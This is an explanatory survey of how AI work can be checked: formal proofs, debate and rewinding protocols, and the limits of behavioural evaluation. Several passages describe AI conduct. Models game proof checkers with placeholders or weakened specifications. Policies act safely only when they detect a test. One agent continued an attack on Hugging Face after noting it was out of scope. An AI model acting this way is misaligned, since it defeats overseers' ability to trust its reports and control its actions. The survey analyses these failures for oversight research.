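Breen and colleagues built a system that produced 127 verified programs for easy and medium competition problems. When they ran these programs on the competition's original tests, only 38 passed. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, and none failed by giving a wrong answer. Translating Dafny into Python caused part of the slowness, but the specifications also generally didn't limit running time or memory.

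### Rewarding and accepting work by proof

A proof checker can supply the reward in reinforcement learning. The computer scientist David Dalrymple argues in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that this reward is much harder to hack than one based on tests, because a proof has to cover every case. A program that passes its tests by memorising the expected results can't satisfy a postcondition that applies to all inputs.

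People can also use the checker to decide which finished work to accept. Kleppmann would rather have a model prove its code correct than have people review it, and he expects people will eventually stop reading such code, as they have stopped reading the machine code that compilers produce. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from programs to individual answers. A model that computes someone's tax would return the amount and a proof that it follows from the signed inputs under published rules. Before acting on the answer, the recipient would check the proof and commit a record of the answer to a ledger that nobody can alter.

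Both uses depend on stopping the model from passing the checker without proving what was asked. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) lists ways a model can do this. It can insert *sorry*, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, or *assume(false)*, which makes the verifier assume a contradiction. It can also rewrite the postcondition as *true*. A script can block most such moves by banning certain words and locking the specification. Breen and colleagues used such a script, but their system still relied on a model's label to accept work, because a language model looked for cheating that the script would miss, such as redefining a term so that a condition always holds.

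### How often models succeed

Bursuc and colleagues use *vericoding* to mean generating a program together with a proof that it meets a given formal specification. In September 2025 they published 12,504 such specifications and tested nine models on the ones that passed their quality checks, usually with five attempts per task. The best single model solved 67.5% of the tasks in Dafny, 30.9% in Verus (a verifier for Rust programs), and 17.9% in Lean. The more widely quoted rates of 82%, 44% and 27% count a task as solved if at least one of the nine models solved it.

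Later systems use the verifier's error messages to repair failed attempts. Breen and colleagues allowed 20 rounds of repair on 250 competition problems. Their system solved 56.4% of the problems, while GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% with a single attempt. On the hard problems, their system solved only 28%.

In both projects the model received the specification. In *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026), the system started from natural-language descriptions, so it had to write the specification too.

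| Work | Benchmark and language | What the model writes | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, September 2025 | DafnyBench, Dafny | Proof hints only | 89% |
| Breen and colleagues, June 2026 | DafnyBench, Dafny | Proof hints only | 92.7% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, September 2025 | Vericoding benchmark, Dafny | Program and proof | 67.5% |
| Breen and colleagues, June 2026 | LCB-Pro-Dafny, Dafny | Program and proof | 56.4% |
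| Vempaty and colleagues, 2026 | VeriContest, Rust | Specification, program and proof | 7.8% |

Models succeed far less often when they have to write everything, but the problems, languages and numbers of attempts also differ, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of writing the specification. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of solved tasks and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated from another language, so some successes show less than they appear to. Most of their tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code.

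Models have done better in mathematics, where they have had more formal proofs to learn from. Bursuc and colleagues cite Seed-Prover, which by August 2025 had proved 78.1% of a collection of formalised olympiad problems and over half of PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. Together with a separate geometry program, it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Unlike olympiad problems, which are short and whose meaning mathematicians agree on, software specifications are often long and open to interpretation.

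### Guaranteed Safe AI

A proof about a sorting function concerns only the program. Alignment concerns what an AI system does to people and things around it, and Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a way to bring those effects into a proof. Their framework has three parts:

- a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings
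- a *safety specification*, a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which produces evidence that anyone can audit that the system meets the specification if the world model is right

For a self-driving car, the world model would describe how vehicles and pedestrians can move, and the specification would limit the probability of a collision. The verifier would show that the car stays within the limit in every situation the model allows. Its output might be a full proof or an upper bound on the probability of failure. Where neither is possible, Dalrymple and colleagues would accept an estimate of such a bound that becomes reliable as computation increases.

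Proponents of machine-checked proofs argue that testing can't provide the same assurance, because testers may miss a fault and the system may be used in conditions they didn't test. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day.

Both the world model and the specification can be more or less rigorous. At the weak end, a black-box simulator serves as the world model, or a panel of human judges replaces the specification. At the strong end, engineers derive the model from the laws of physics, or write down everything people want in every context. Dalrymple and colleagues expect different parts of a system to suit different levels of rigor. For a self-driving car, an engineer might model a sensor exactly but describe a pedestrian only as a set of possible movements. The verifier would then have to show that the car is safe for each movement.

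Unlike most rewards, their specifications can also be satisfied completely, after which a system gains nothing by optimizing further. Viewing time, one of the measures Karpathy lists, has no such limit.

### Where Safeguarded AI stands in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to this approach in a programme called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that developers should deploy powerful systems only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine teams working on applications. One team was writing safety specifications for an AI system that would coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and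 batteries on Britain's power grid.

The programme's plans have since changed. General-purpose models improved faster than Dalrymple had expected, so in late 2025 ARIA cancelled a competition to fund specialised machine learning for the project. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, Nora Ammann is now director and Dalrymple is technical adviser, and ARIA has dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications such as power grids. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 instead invited teams to build verified security software or to attack it.

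In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann explains that £18 million has moved from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof. The programme runs until the end of 2027. Ammann thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before, and gives priority to making society more resilient. She points to HACMS, an earlier American military programme in which verified software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attack on real machines such as a helicopter.

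This scales back the 2024 ambition, at least in the short term. Verified security software limits the damage that human or AI attackers can do, but it doesn't guarantee that any AI system behaves well. However, the world model can be much simpler, because most of what the proof has to cover happens inside a computer.

### Model weights and the physical world

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a popular software-testing tool, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that it is hopeless to prove something about the network itself, which would be the most direct way to guarantee an AI system's conduct. Even a small language model has billions of parameters, he points out, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Computers also round numbers as they calculate, so a proof that treats the parameters as exact doesn't apply to the network that actually runs.

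Supporters mostly accept this and propose verifying something other than the network itself. Tegmark wants networks to write verified software that people then use in place of the network. Ammann describes a system in which a monitor watches the AI controller and a simpler backup controller can take over. The proof then covers the behaviour of the whole system and doesn't require explaining every parameter.

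Hatfield-Dodds supports verified software but thinks it leaves the main safety problem open. People use neural networks for tasks where they outperform explicit programs, so a developer who refuses to deploy them will lose to one who deploys them. A verified tool can also become an agent if someone repeatedly asks it for the best next action and feeds each answer to a robot. Tegmark conjectures in reply that as networks get more capable, they will be able to turn more of what they have learned into verifiable code. No experiment has tested this on the tasks where networks have the greatest advantage.

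Hatfield-Dodds argues that Guaranteed Safe AI only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the world model matches reality. He cites a proposal by Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to require proof that DNA is safe for people before a machine synthesises it. Biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, so nobody could write the model that such a proof requires.

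Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps but less than 1% for 5,000, so the guarantee weakens quickly for a long-running agent. The formula makes the assumed error rate explicit, but somebody still has to justify the value of ε.

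They also argue that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair answer to anyone who prefers informal testing. They suggest, less convincingly, that if AI systems can plan reliably enough to threaten humanity, accurate world models must be possible. But people may not be able to write down or audit the model that a capable AI system uses internally.

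### Errors in the checker

A proof's guarantee also depends on the checker working correctly. Ammann promises that every theorem stored in a planned database will be true "modulo the proof checker and its axioms". Because any statement follows logically from a contradiction, a single bug that lets someone prove a contradiction would let them prove anything.

The developers of Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, keep a public list of past bugs that allowed proofs of false statements. Human mathematicians rarely run into these bugs by accident. A model trained against the checker would be more likely to exploit them, because training would reinforce any trick that worked.

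Kleppmann argues that sneaking a false proof past a checker is virtually impossible because the checker is a small program that other people have verified. Verifying a checker takes another proof assistant, so some trust is still required. But because checkers are small, different teams can write separate ones for the same language, and a developer can require all of them to accept a proof. A false proof would then have to exploit a flaw that the checkers share. Dafny's solver is harder to duplicate because it is much larger.

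### Proofs of the wrong statement

A flawless checker would still have accepted the sorting function that returns an empty list. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) names the two ways a specification can miss what people meant. A specification is *unsound* if a wrong program can satisfy it, as in the sorting example, which leads to false acceptances. It is *incomplete* if a correct program can fail it, which leads to false rejections.

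A high rate of "verified" code can provide almost no evidence that the code is correct. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an existing system that writes Dafny programs for simple coding problems, and Dafny accepted 99.1% of its outputs. Of those accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, so Dafny had confirmed that they would terminate and that their operations were well defined, but not that they solved the problem. The example in the system's prompt had no postcondition either, so the model wasn't cheating by leaving them out.

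A specification can include a postcondition that is too weak. For example, one program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only a result of at least zero. Given 5, 3 and 7, the program returns 0 and passes. One remedy is to turn the postcondition into a program and run it on known wrong answers to see whether it rejects them. This catches the error, but somebody has to supply the wrong answers, so the method has the same limits as testing.

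The problem affects more than one system. *Spec-Harness* (2026) examined 14,934 specifications that various automatic tools had written and a verifier had accepted, and found that 25.7% either had no postcondition or came with code that the model had altered. For one tool, most specifications with a postcondition also had a precondition that ruled out every valid input, which left nothing to prove about the program. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested models on 1,403 C programs and found that when the code was wrong, the model sometimes wrote a specification that fitted the faulty code instead of the requirement, so a verifier could accept the code. Better prompts reduced this problem but didn't remove it.

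Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that requires each program to have at least one postcondition that refers to a separately written specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the programs that met this requirement still failed hidden tests. Those failure rates are far lower than without a postcondition, but still too high for people to stop reading the code.

### People check the question

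Some supporters respond with a narrower claim. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) proposes that machines check proofs and people check the statements being proved. He accepts that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof. But a statement is usually much shorter than its proof, so people have much less to read. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, while its proof takes hundreds of pages. Kleppmann gives a software example, seL4, which had 8,700 lines of code in 2009 and needed 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work. If models write the proofs, experts can spend their time on the specification.

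Miranda illustrates the need with OpenAI's May 2026 report that a model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. He admits he doesn't understand the construction well enough to judge it. With a formal proof, he would need to understand only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions.

How much reading this saves depends on the field. A theorem about whole numbers uses definitions that mathematicians settled long ago, but a specification for new software may introduce dozens of its own, and a mistake in any of them can make the result meaningless. Ammann similarly argues that as proofs become easier to produce, trust rests more on the specifications and assumptions. Her programme is funding tools that would help people audit these, for instance by showing them unexpected cases that a specification allows.

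Miranda sees no reason in principle why feelings and values couldn't have formal definitions too. Others who want proofs are more cautious. Avni and colleagues limit their method to rules that a program can decide, and exclude free-form prose and the question of whether a rule is right. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Unlike tax law, where an authority has already written the rules, harmful advice would first need a definition that others accept, and a proof checker can't help someone write one.

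## The case for reducing large claims to small checkable ones

A proof checker is useful only when someone can state the whole claim in a formal language, and for many kinds of work nobody can. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of training a model to write long legal contracts. Only human judgement can settle whether each passage is right, so someone would have to read a whole contract carefully to produce a single training label. Some researchers hope to avoid this by making the model defend its work while a person or a program questions it, until only a small part of the claim is left to check.

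### Questions the model can't predict

The method comes from interactive proofs, which computer scientists have studied since the 1980s. A powerful *prover*, which may be lying, tries to convince a much weaker *verifier* that a claim is true. The verifier asks questions, some of them random, and then accepts or rejects the claim. An honest prover should be able to convince the verifier of a true claim, and the chance that a dishonest prover convinces it of a false one should be small and known in advance.

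Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, mention a well-known example, Freivalds' check of a matrix product. Suppose a model claims that two tables of numbers, A and B, multiply to give a third, C. If each has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, repeating the work by the usual method takes a billion multiplications. The verifier can instead pick a random list *r* of 1,000 zeros and ones and compare A(B*r*) with C*r*, which takes about three million. If C is right, the two results always match.

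If C has a wrong entry, the two results differ for at least half of all possible lists. If the wrong entry is in column 7, for example, switching the seventh number in *r* between 0 and 1 changes the gap between the two results in that entry's row by exactly the size of the error. The gap therefore can't be zero both before and after the switch. Every list has a partner that differs only in the seventh number, and at least one of the two exposes the error.

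A false claim passes one round at most half the time. Each further round with a fresh list halves that bound, to 1/1,024 after ten rounds and less than one in a million after twenty. The prover has to commit to C before it sees the lists, because otherwise it could choose errors that cancel out.

When a person does the checking, each extra round gives them another chance to reject a true claim by mistake, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Someone who carries out each check correctly 99% of the time might accept a true claim after twenty rounds only about 82% of the time.

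Random questions also work poorly when an error shows up in only one place. Zhang and colleagues describe a conference organiser who checks a schedule's requirements at random. If one requirement out of 200 fails, a single random check finds it 0.5% of the time. Reducing the chance of missing it to one in a million would take about 2,760 random checks, so the organiser would do better to check all 200. Freivalds' check avoids this because a single wrong entry affects the result for at least half of the possible questions.

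### Two models dispute a claim

A second model could look for the error instead. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two models to compete in front of a judge. Both models answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and one model's gain is the other's loss. After training, a model can answer questions without a debate.

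One of their examples is a dispute over how many prime numbers there are in a range. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven below 16, when there are actually six:

1. Alice divides her total into four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the second count.
2. She divides those three into one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the second count again.
3. She divides those two into one from 12 to 13 and one from 14 to 15. Bob disputes the last one.
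4. She says that 14 isn't prime and 15 is. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

Alice could have lied at a different point, but her counts for the two halves have to add up to her total, so a false total leaves at least one false half for Bob to dispute. For a range of about a million numbers, the debate needs twenty divisions. The judge does some addition and tests one number, without knowing the right total.

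Irving and colleagues expect debates in ordinary language to narrow in a similar way. If Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali, Alice might reply that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob could answer that an express passport service takes two weeks. The debate follows this one line of argument and leaves out everything else that might matter, on the assumption that each side has picked its strongest point.

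### What the theory assumes

A judge that checks one model's answer, along with any supporting certificate, can handle the problems in NP. Irving and colleagues proved that debate extends this to PSPACE, the problems a program can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if doing so would take impractically long. One such problem is working out who wins a board game of limited length when both sides play perfectly. The result assumes that both debaters play optimally and that the judge is right about the last step. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy because they don't expect trained models to solve all such problems.

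The original debate scheme could require the honest debater to simulate an exponential number of steps, which no real model could do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many.

The judge may also have very little to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) analyse a debate in which Alice writes out every step of a calculation and Bob points to one he says is wrong. For a calculation with about a million elementary steps, the judge reads 20 bits to find the disputed step and three more to check it. The number of bits doesn't show how hard that final check would be for a person.

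The most important assumption is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say has to be tested separately for each setting. The assumption can fail when a dishonest debater constructs an argument whose flaw is very hard to find. Chen and colleagues cite work on these *obfuscated arguments*, in which the honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to point to the faulty step.

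People may also misjudge the last step. Irving and colleagues warn that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The verdicts varied widely, and combining them gave unreliable results.

Irving and colleagues tested a simple version of debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that received only six pixels of each image. With random pixels, it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name a digit at the start and stick to it, and 74.4% of the time without that rule. The debaters also couldn't lie about the pixels, so the judge always had some reliable information.

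### Resetting a model instead of trusting its rival

Chen and colleagues think it is unrealistic to assume two equally capable models, one of them truthful. Interactive proofs with a single prover can also handle every problem in PSPACE, but the standard methods need a full mathematical description of the computation, which nobody has for a lawyer's judgement. Theorists treat such a judgement as an *oracle*, which the verifier can query but not inspect.

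No efficient method with a single prover works for every computation that uses an oracle. If the result depends on every oracle answer being right, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore limit their main method to *robust* computations, whose result stays the same when a small share of the answers is wrong. They argue that this is a natural requirement for human judgement, because people make mistakes and a result that one mistake could reverse wouldn't mean much.

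*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work of checking by resetting the model between questions. The model first works through the whole computation, including the answers it claims the expert would give. The verifier then saves the model's state and asks for one item from the record of that computation, restoring the saved state before asking for another. Since the restored state contains no trace of the earlier question, the model can't adjust its next answer to fit. The verifier checks that the record is consistent and compares a random sample of the claimed answers with the expert's real ones. The guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the reset doesn't erase.

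Suppose a computation's result would stay the same even if up to 30% of the expert's answers were wrong. A model that claims a false result with a consistent record must have got more than 30% of those answers wrong. A random sample of 80 answers would miss every error with a probability below 0.7⁸⁰, or about one in 2.5 trillion. The sample doesn't have to grow with the computation, as long as it takes the same share of errors to change the result.

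The team tested this with a digit classifier like the one in the debate experiment. For each image, the computation ran the classifier on many random six-pixel views and took a majority vote on whether they showed a given digit. The number of views ranged from 256 to 67 million, but the verifier typically needed only 74 to 80 answers from the classifier. With 67 million views, the verifier took 12% as long as the direct computation, and the prover took about 60 times as long as the direct computation.

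The experiment demonstrated how much work the method takes, while the limit on cheating comes from a mathematical proof. The team picked 50 images for which the vote wasn't close, and no language model took part. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier could estimate a simple majority vote without a prover by sampling about as many views itself. The method is needed for computations that process the answers further or use them to choose later questions, but the experiment didn't include any of these.

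### Debate with a weaker judge

Experiments on debate between language models have given mixed results. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate helped in earlier studies where the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see, but helped less when the judge could see everything. They tested this second, harder case with 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark.

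In the experiment, a stronger model wrote a solution and argued for it. The same model, acting as a critic, then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the weaker model also judged solutions without the critic's response. The researchers scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly. They also reviewed transcripts to see whether the judge had done its own check of the solution when it reached the right verdict.

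| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score with critic, points | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

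The last two changes in score were too small to distinguish from chance, and the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no useful advantage, and the judges more often just summarised its opinion. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs.

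Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. Fewer false acceptances would help in training. But one critique did about as well as a full exchange of rebuttals, so the result gives little support to the theory that debate works by narrowing a dispute. Elasky and colleagues measured only the quality of the labels and didn't train a model on them. Training would have given the debaters a reason to find arguments that fool the judge.

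### How much labelling is left

A judge's verdict on a debate is a label, whether the judge is a person or a model. A program can settle the dispute about prime numbers without a label by testing the last number, but a dispute about a contract may end with someone deciding what a clause means. Debate reduces what that person has to consider from the whole contract to one clause, so the label should be easier to get right.

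Debate doesn't reduce the number of labels, because every answer scored in training would still need a verdict. Irving and colleagues suggest having people judge only some debates and training a reward model to predict their verdicts. They expect the reward model to need less data than the debaters, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. Most of the training would then still rely on a model's labels.

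Rewinding can increase the number of labels. A reviewer who reads a whole document gives one verdict, whereas the verifier in the digit experiment needed about 80 answers for each result. With a human expert as the oracle, rewinding would save time only if the full computation needed far more than 80 judgements, or if each small judgement took much less time than reading the document.

The labels also determine what counts as correct. In the digit experiment, the verifier confirmed the result of the classifier's vote, not which digit the image showed. If an expert makes the same mistake throughout a set of records, an honest prover will repeat it and the verifier will accept it.

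### Judgements that don't combine

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises two objections to breaking up large claims. The team, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal. The paper covers hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and which people judge with systematic errors. Its main example is deciding whether a new AI system is safe enough to deploy.

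Breaking up such a task can leave subquestions that experts still disagree about, such as how far results from a model deliberately trained to misbehave apply to a different system. The judge can't settle that by looking at a single line of the results, and an error could invalidate the whole assessment. Bowkis and colleagues accept that the method is still useful if each subquestion is easier to judge than the original, but whether that is true for AI safety research is an open question.

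Combining the answers is also difficult when they are uncertain and related. Suppose ten studies each suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were misleading would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if all ten are misleading exactly when one shared assumption is false, the chance is still 20%. Someone could judge each study correctly and still be far too confident in the conclusion because they treated the errors as independent.

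Errors in the twenty rounds of Freivalds' check are independent because the verifier chooses a new random list each time, but choosing at random which of ten existing studies to read doesn't make the errors in those studies independent.

Debate is also less suited to this kind of evidence than to a logical argument, because one weak study doesn't refute a conclusion that nine others support, whereas one false step refutes a proof. Irving and colleagues anticipated part of this problem in 2018 and suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the stated confidence is too high. That doesn't solve the problem of related errors, because the combined estimate can be wrong even when each stated confidence is right. Selecting a few key studies would make the estimate simpler, but if an AI agent selects them, people have to trust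 its judgement about which ones matter.

### Claims that one fact can settle

Some claims avoid both objections. A person can check a model's claim that a company's records contain a payment to a particular supplier by reading one page, the invoice the model cites. The model may have searched thousands of pages to find it, but nobody has to repeat the search or combine uncertain evidence. The same is true of claims that a schedule contains a conflict or that one contract clause plainly contradicts another.

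It is harder to check that the records contain no such payment. If only one of 1,000 pages shows the payment, a random sample of 80 pages has an 8% chance of including it. The claim also isn't robust, because a single page can reverse it, so the guarantee for rewinding doesn't apply. This limits one use that Guan and colleagues suggest, checking a model's verdict on which laws a company has broken. The method might suit finding a pattern of underpayment across hundreds of payslips, but not finding one bribe.

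Debate is more promising here because a rival model could win by producing the invoice, which rewards it for searching every page. If it finds nothing, the judge's confidence should depend on how well the rival searches and whether it had access to all the records.

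## The case that safety depends on what cannot be checked

Many questions about the safety of an AI system are harder to check than whether a company's records contain an invoice. A rival model can search for the invoice as often as the judge likes, and a failed search harms nobody. Researchers who doubt that automatic checks are enough to align AI argue that nobody can safely measure the property that matters most, that passing a set of tests doesn't show what a system does elsewhere, that a right answer doesn't show that the reasoning behind it was sound, and that people disagree about what counts as good.

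### Measuring the property directly would be dangerous

Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents does research on aligning the next. The research ends in an estimate of the probability that the new agent is *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys the agent.

The direct way to test whether a new agent would do grave harm is to give it the chance, but nobody can do that safely. Researchers instead study stand-ins, such as honesty tests, measurements of activity inside the network, and experiments on weaker models. They then judge how far the results apply to the agent they want to deploy.

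A program can score many of the stand-ins, but judging their relevance is a *hard-to-supervise fuzzy task*, meaning it has no clear criteria of success and people make systematic errors when they judge the result. Deciding whether a photograph shows a bus meets only the first condition, since people recognise a bus reliably even though they can't write down exactly what makes something look like one. Adding more judges may not correct a systematic error, because they are likely to make the same mistake.

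Science has often recovered from shared mistakes through trial and error. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, although they had no good evidence for it. Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 led physicists to give up the idea. Trial and error worked here because experiments could expose the mistake, and because believing in the aether for decades did little damage. Bowkis and colleagues point out that psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test, has corrected itself less well.

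A developer who mistakenly judges a dangerous agent to be safe could deploy it before anything reveals the mistake, and the consequences might be too severe to allow a second attempt. An agent that hid its conduct would also hide the evidence of the mistake.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the Institute's alignment team, compares this with training an AI system to make money. A developer could have it trade with pretend money, then real money, and finally reward it for raising a company's value by any legal means. Each step measures the goal more directly and carries more risk, but the risk may rise gradually. Even a reckless company would learn something from the last step. Alignment may have no such gradual path from safe stand-ins to the real test, in which case AI agents could speed up capabilities research more than alignment research.

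Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes by AI agents doing research to be harder to find than those by human researchers, even if the agents aren't scheming. Training on reviewers' approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that few people would think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming under the file name "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

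The argument is strongest for systems whose first serious failure would be hidden or irreversible. Current systems give developers feedback. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, cites an investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent had written that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that it should carry on because its peers were attacking too. Developers can learn from such an explicit record. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, partly because the models state their intentions in their reasoning. They doubt that this will last once systems exceed human ability, but that is a forecast, and no experiment has yet shown when the feedback would fail.

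### Different policies can pass the same tests

Suppose a developer tests a file-management agent on 3,000 disks, all smaller than one terabyte. A *policy* is a rule for what an agent does in each situation, and the agent might have learned either of these:

- Policy A asks the owner before deleting the only copy of a file.
- Policy B does the same on disks smaller than one terabyte, but deletes files without asking on larger ones.

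Both policies produce the same record on every test, so the developer can't tell from the record which one the agent has learned, and testing more small disks won't help. Policy B doesn't require any intention to deceive, because training could produce it by accident if no reward ever depended on what happened to a large disk.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formally defines what the developer is missing. Let θ be an account of how a system behaves in every situation, and let P_θ be the probability distribution over the records that an evaluation E could produce for that system. Then θ is *verifiable* under E if no other account θ′ has P_θ′ = P_θ. Policy A isn't verifiable with small disks, because Policy B gives the same distribution.

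The general result has a short proof. If two policies agree in every situation that the evaluation can reach, each possible record has the same probability under both. Any rule for deciding between them can use only the record, so it can do no better than guessing.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to cross a 10-by-10 grid without stepping in lava. Blue guardrails always surrounded the bridge during the evaluation but only half the time outside the evaluation, where the lava was just as dangerous. One policy always avoided the lava, while the other kept to a safe path when it detected enough guardrails and took a risky shortcut when it didn't. Each policy made 100,000 attempts in each setting.

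| Policy | Failures in the evaluation | Failures outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Avoids lava when it detects guardrails | 0.008% | 48.4% |

The dangerous policy did as well as the safe one in the evaluation. But Santos-Grueiro specified both policies in advance, so the simulation shows only that such a pair can exist and doesn't measure how often training produces one. He also fine-tuned a small language model to give different labels depending on whether its instructions signalled a test, which it did without error on new prompts. The theorem has the same limit as the simulation, because it assumes that such policies are available to the system and doesn't establish whether training favours the simpler policy that behaves the same way everywhere.

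The second policy in the simulation depends on a cue that separates tests from ordinary use. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much an agent's behaviour can differ between the two:

V ≤ √(2I)

Here V is the largest difference between tests and ordinary use in the probability of any kind of action, and I measures how much the agent's observations reveal about whether it is in a test. If they reveal nothing, I is zero and the agent's behaviour can't differ between the two. When tests and ordinary use are equally likely, I is at most about 0.69, the value for an agent that can always tell them apart. Even if I is only 0.005, the formula allows V to reach 0.1, so a harmful action could be 10 percentage points more likely in ordinary use. Realistic tests therefore help, but they have to be very realistic, and a test can't safely include a real opportunity for grave harm.

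### What 3,000 clean trials establish

The developer's 3,000 tests do provide some statistical evidence. If the agent fails at a rate *p* and the trials are independent, the probability that all 3,000 are clean is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which equals 0.05 when *p* is about 0.001. An agent that failed more often than once in 1,000 trials would therefore have had a more than 95% chance of failing at least once. The tests thus put an upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence.

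For other numbers of clean trials, the bound is approximately three divided by the number of trials. A bound of one in a million takes about three million clean trials. A bound of 0.1% may be too weak for a widely used system, since an agent doing a million tasks a day could fail 1,000 times a day without exceeding it.

More seriously, the bound applies only to situations drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose no test used a disk larger than one terabyte, but 2% of the disks in ordinary use are larger, and Policy B destroys an irreplaceable file on half of those. Its failure rate in ordinary use is then 1%, ten times the bound, even though it passed every test.

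Drawing the tests at random from real use would fix this problem, because some of the 3,000 disks would then be large. This approach works best for failures that are fairly common and the owner can recover from. It doesn't help with an event that has never happened, such as an agent's first chance to disable its own monitoring, or with ways of using the agent that emerge after the tests.

Evidence from inside the network might distinguish two policies that give the same answers. Santos-Grueiro sees this as a possible way forward, but notes that researchers still have to show that a given internal feature reflects stable good behaviour rather than a response to the test.

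### Right answers with unreliable reasoning

People also look for evidence about a system's behaviour in the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. RLVR usually rewards only the final answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, examined what this kind of training does to the reasoning. They used two measures:

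- *Causal importance of reasoning* (CIR) shows how much the answer depends on the reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning short at each successive token and made the model answer at once. They then compared the probability it gave to its original answer with the probability after the full reasoning, and averaged the differences. A score near zero means the model had effectively settled on its answer before it began to reason.
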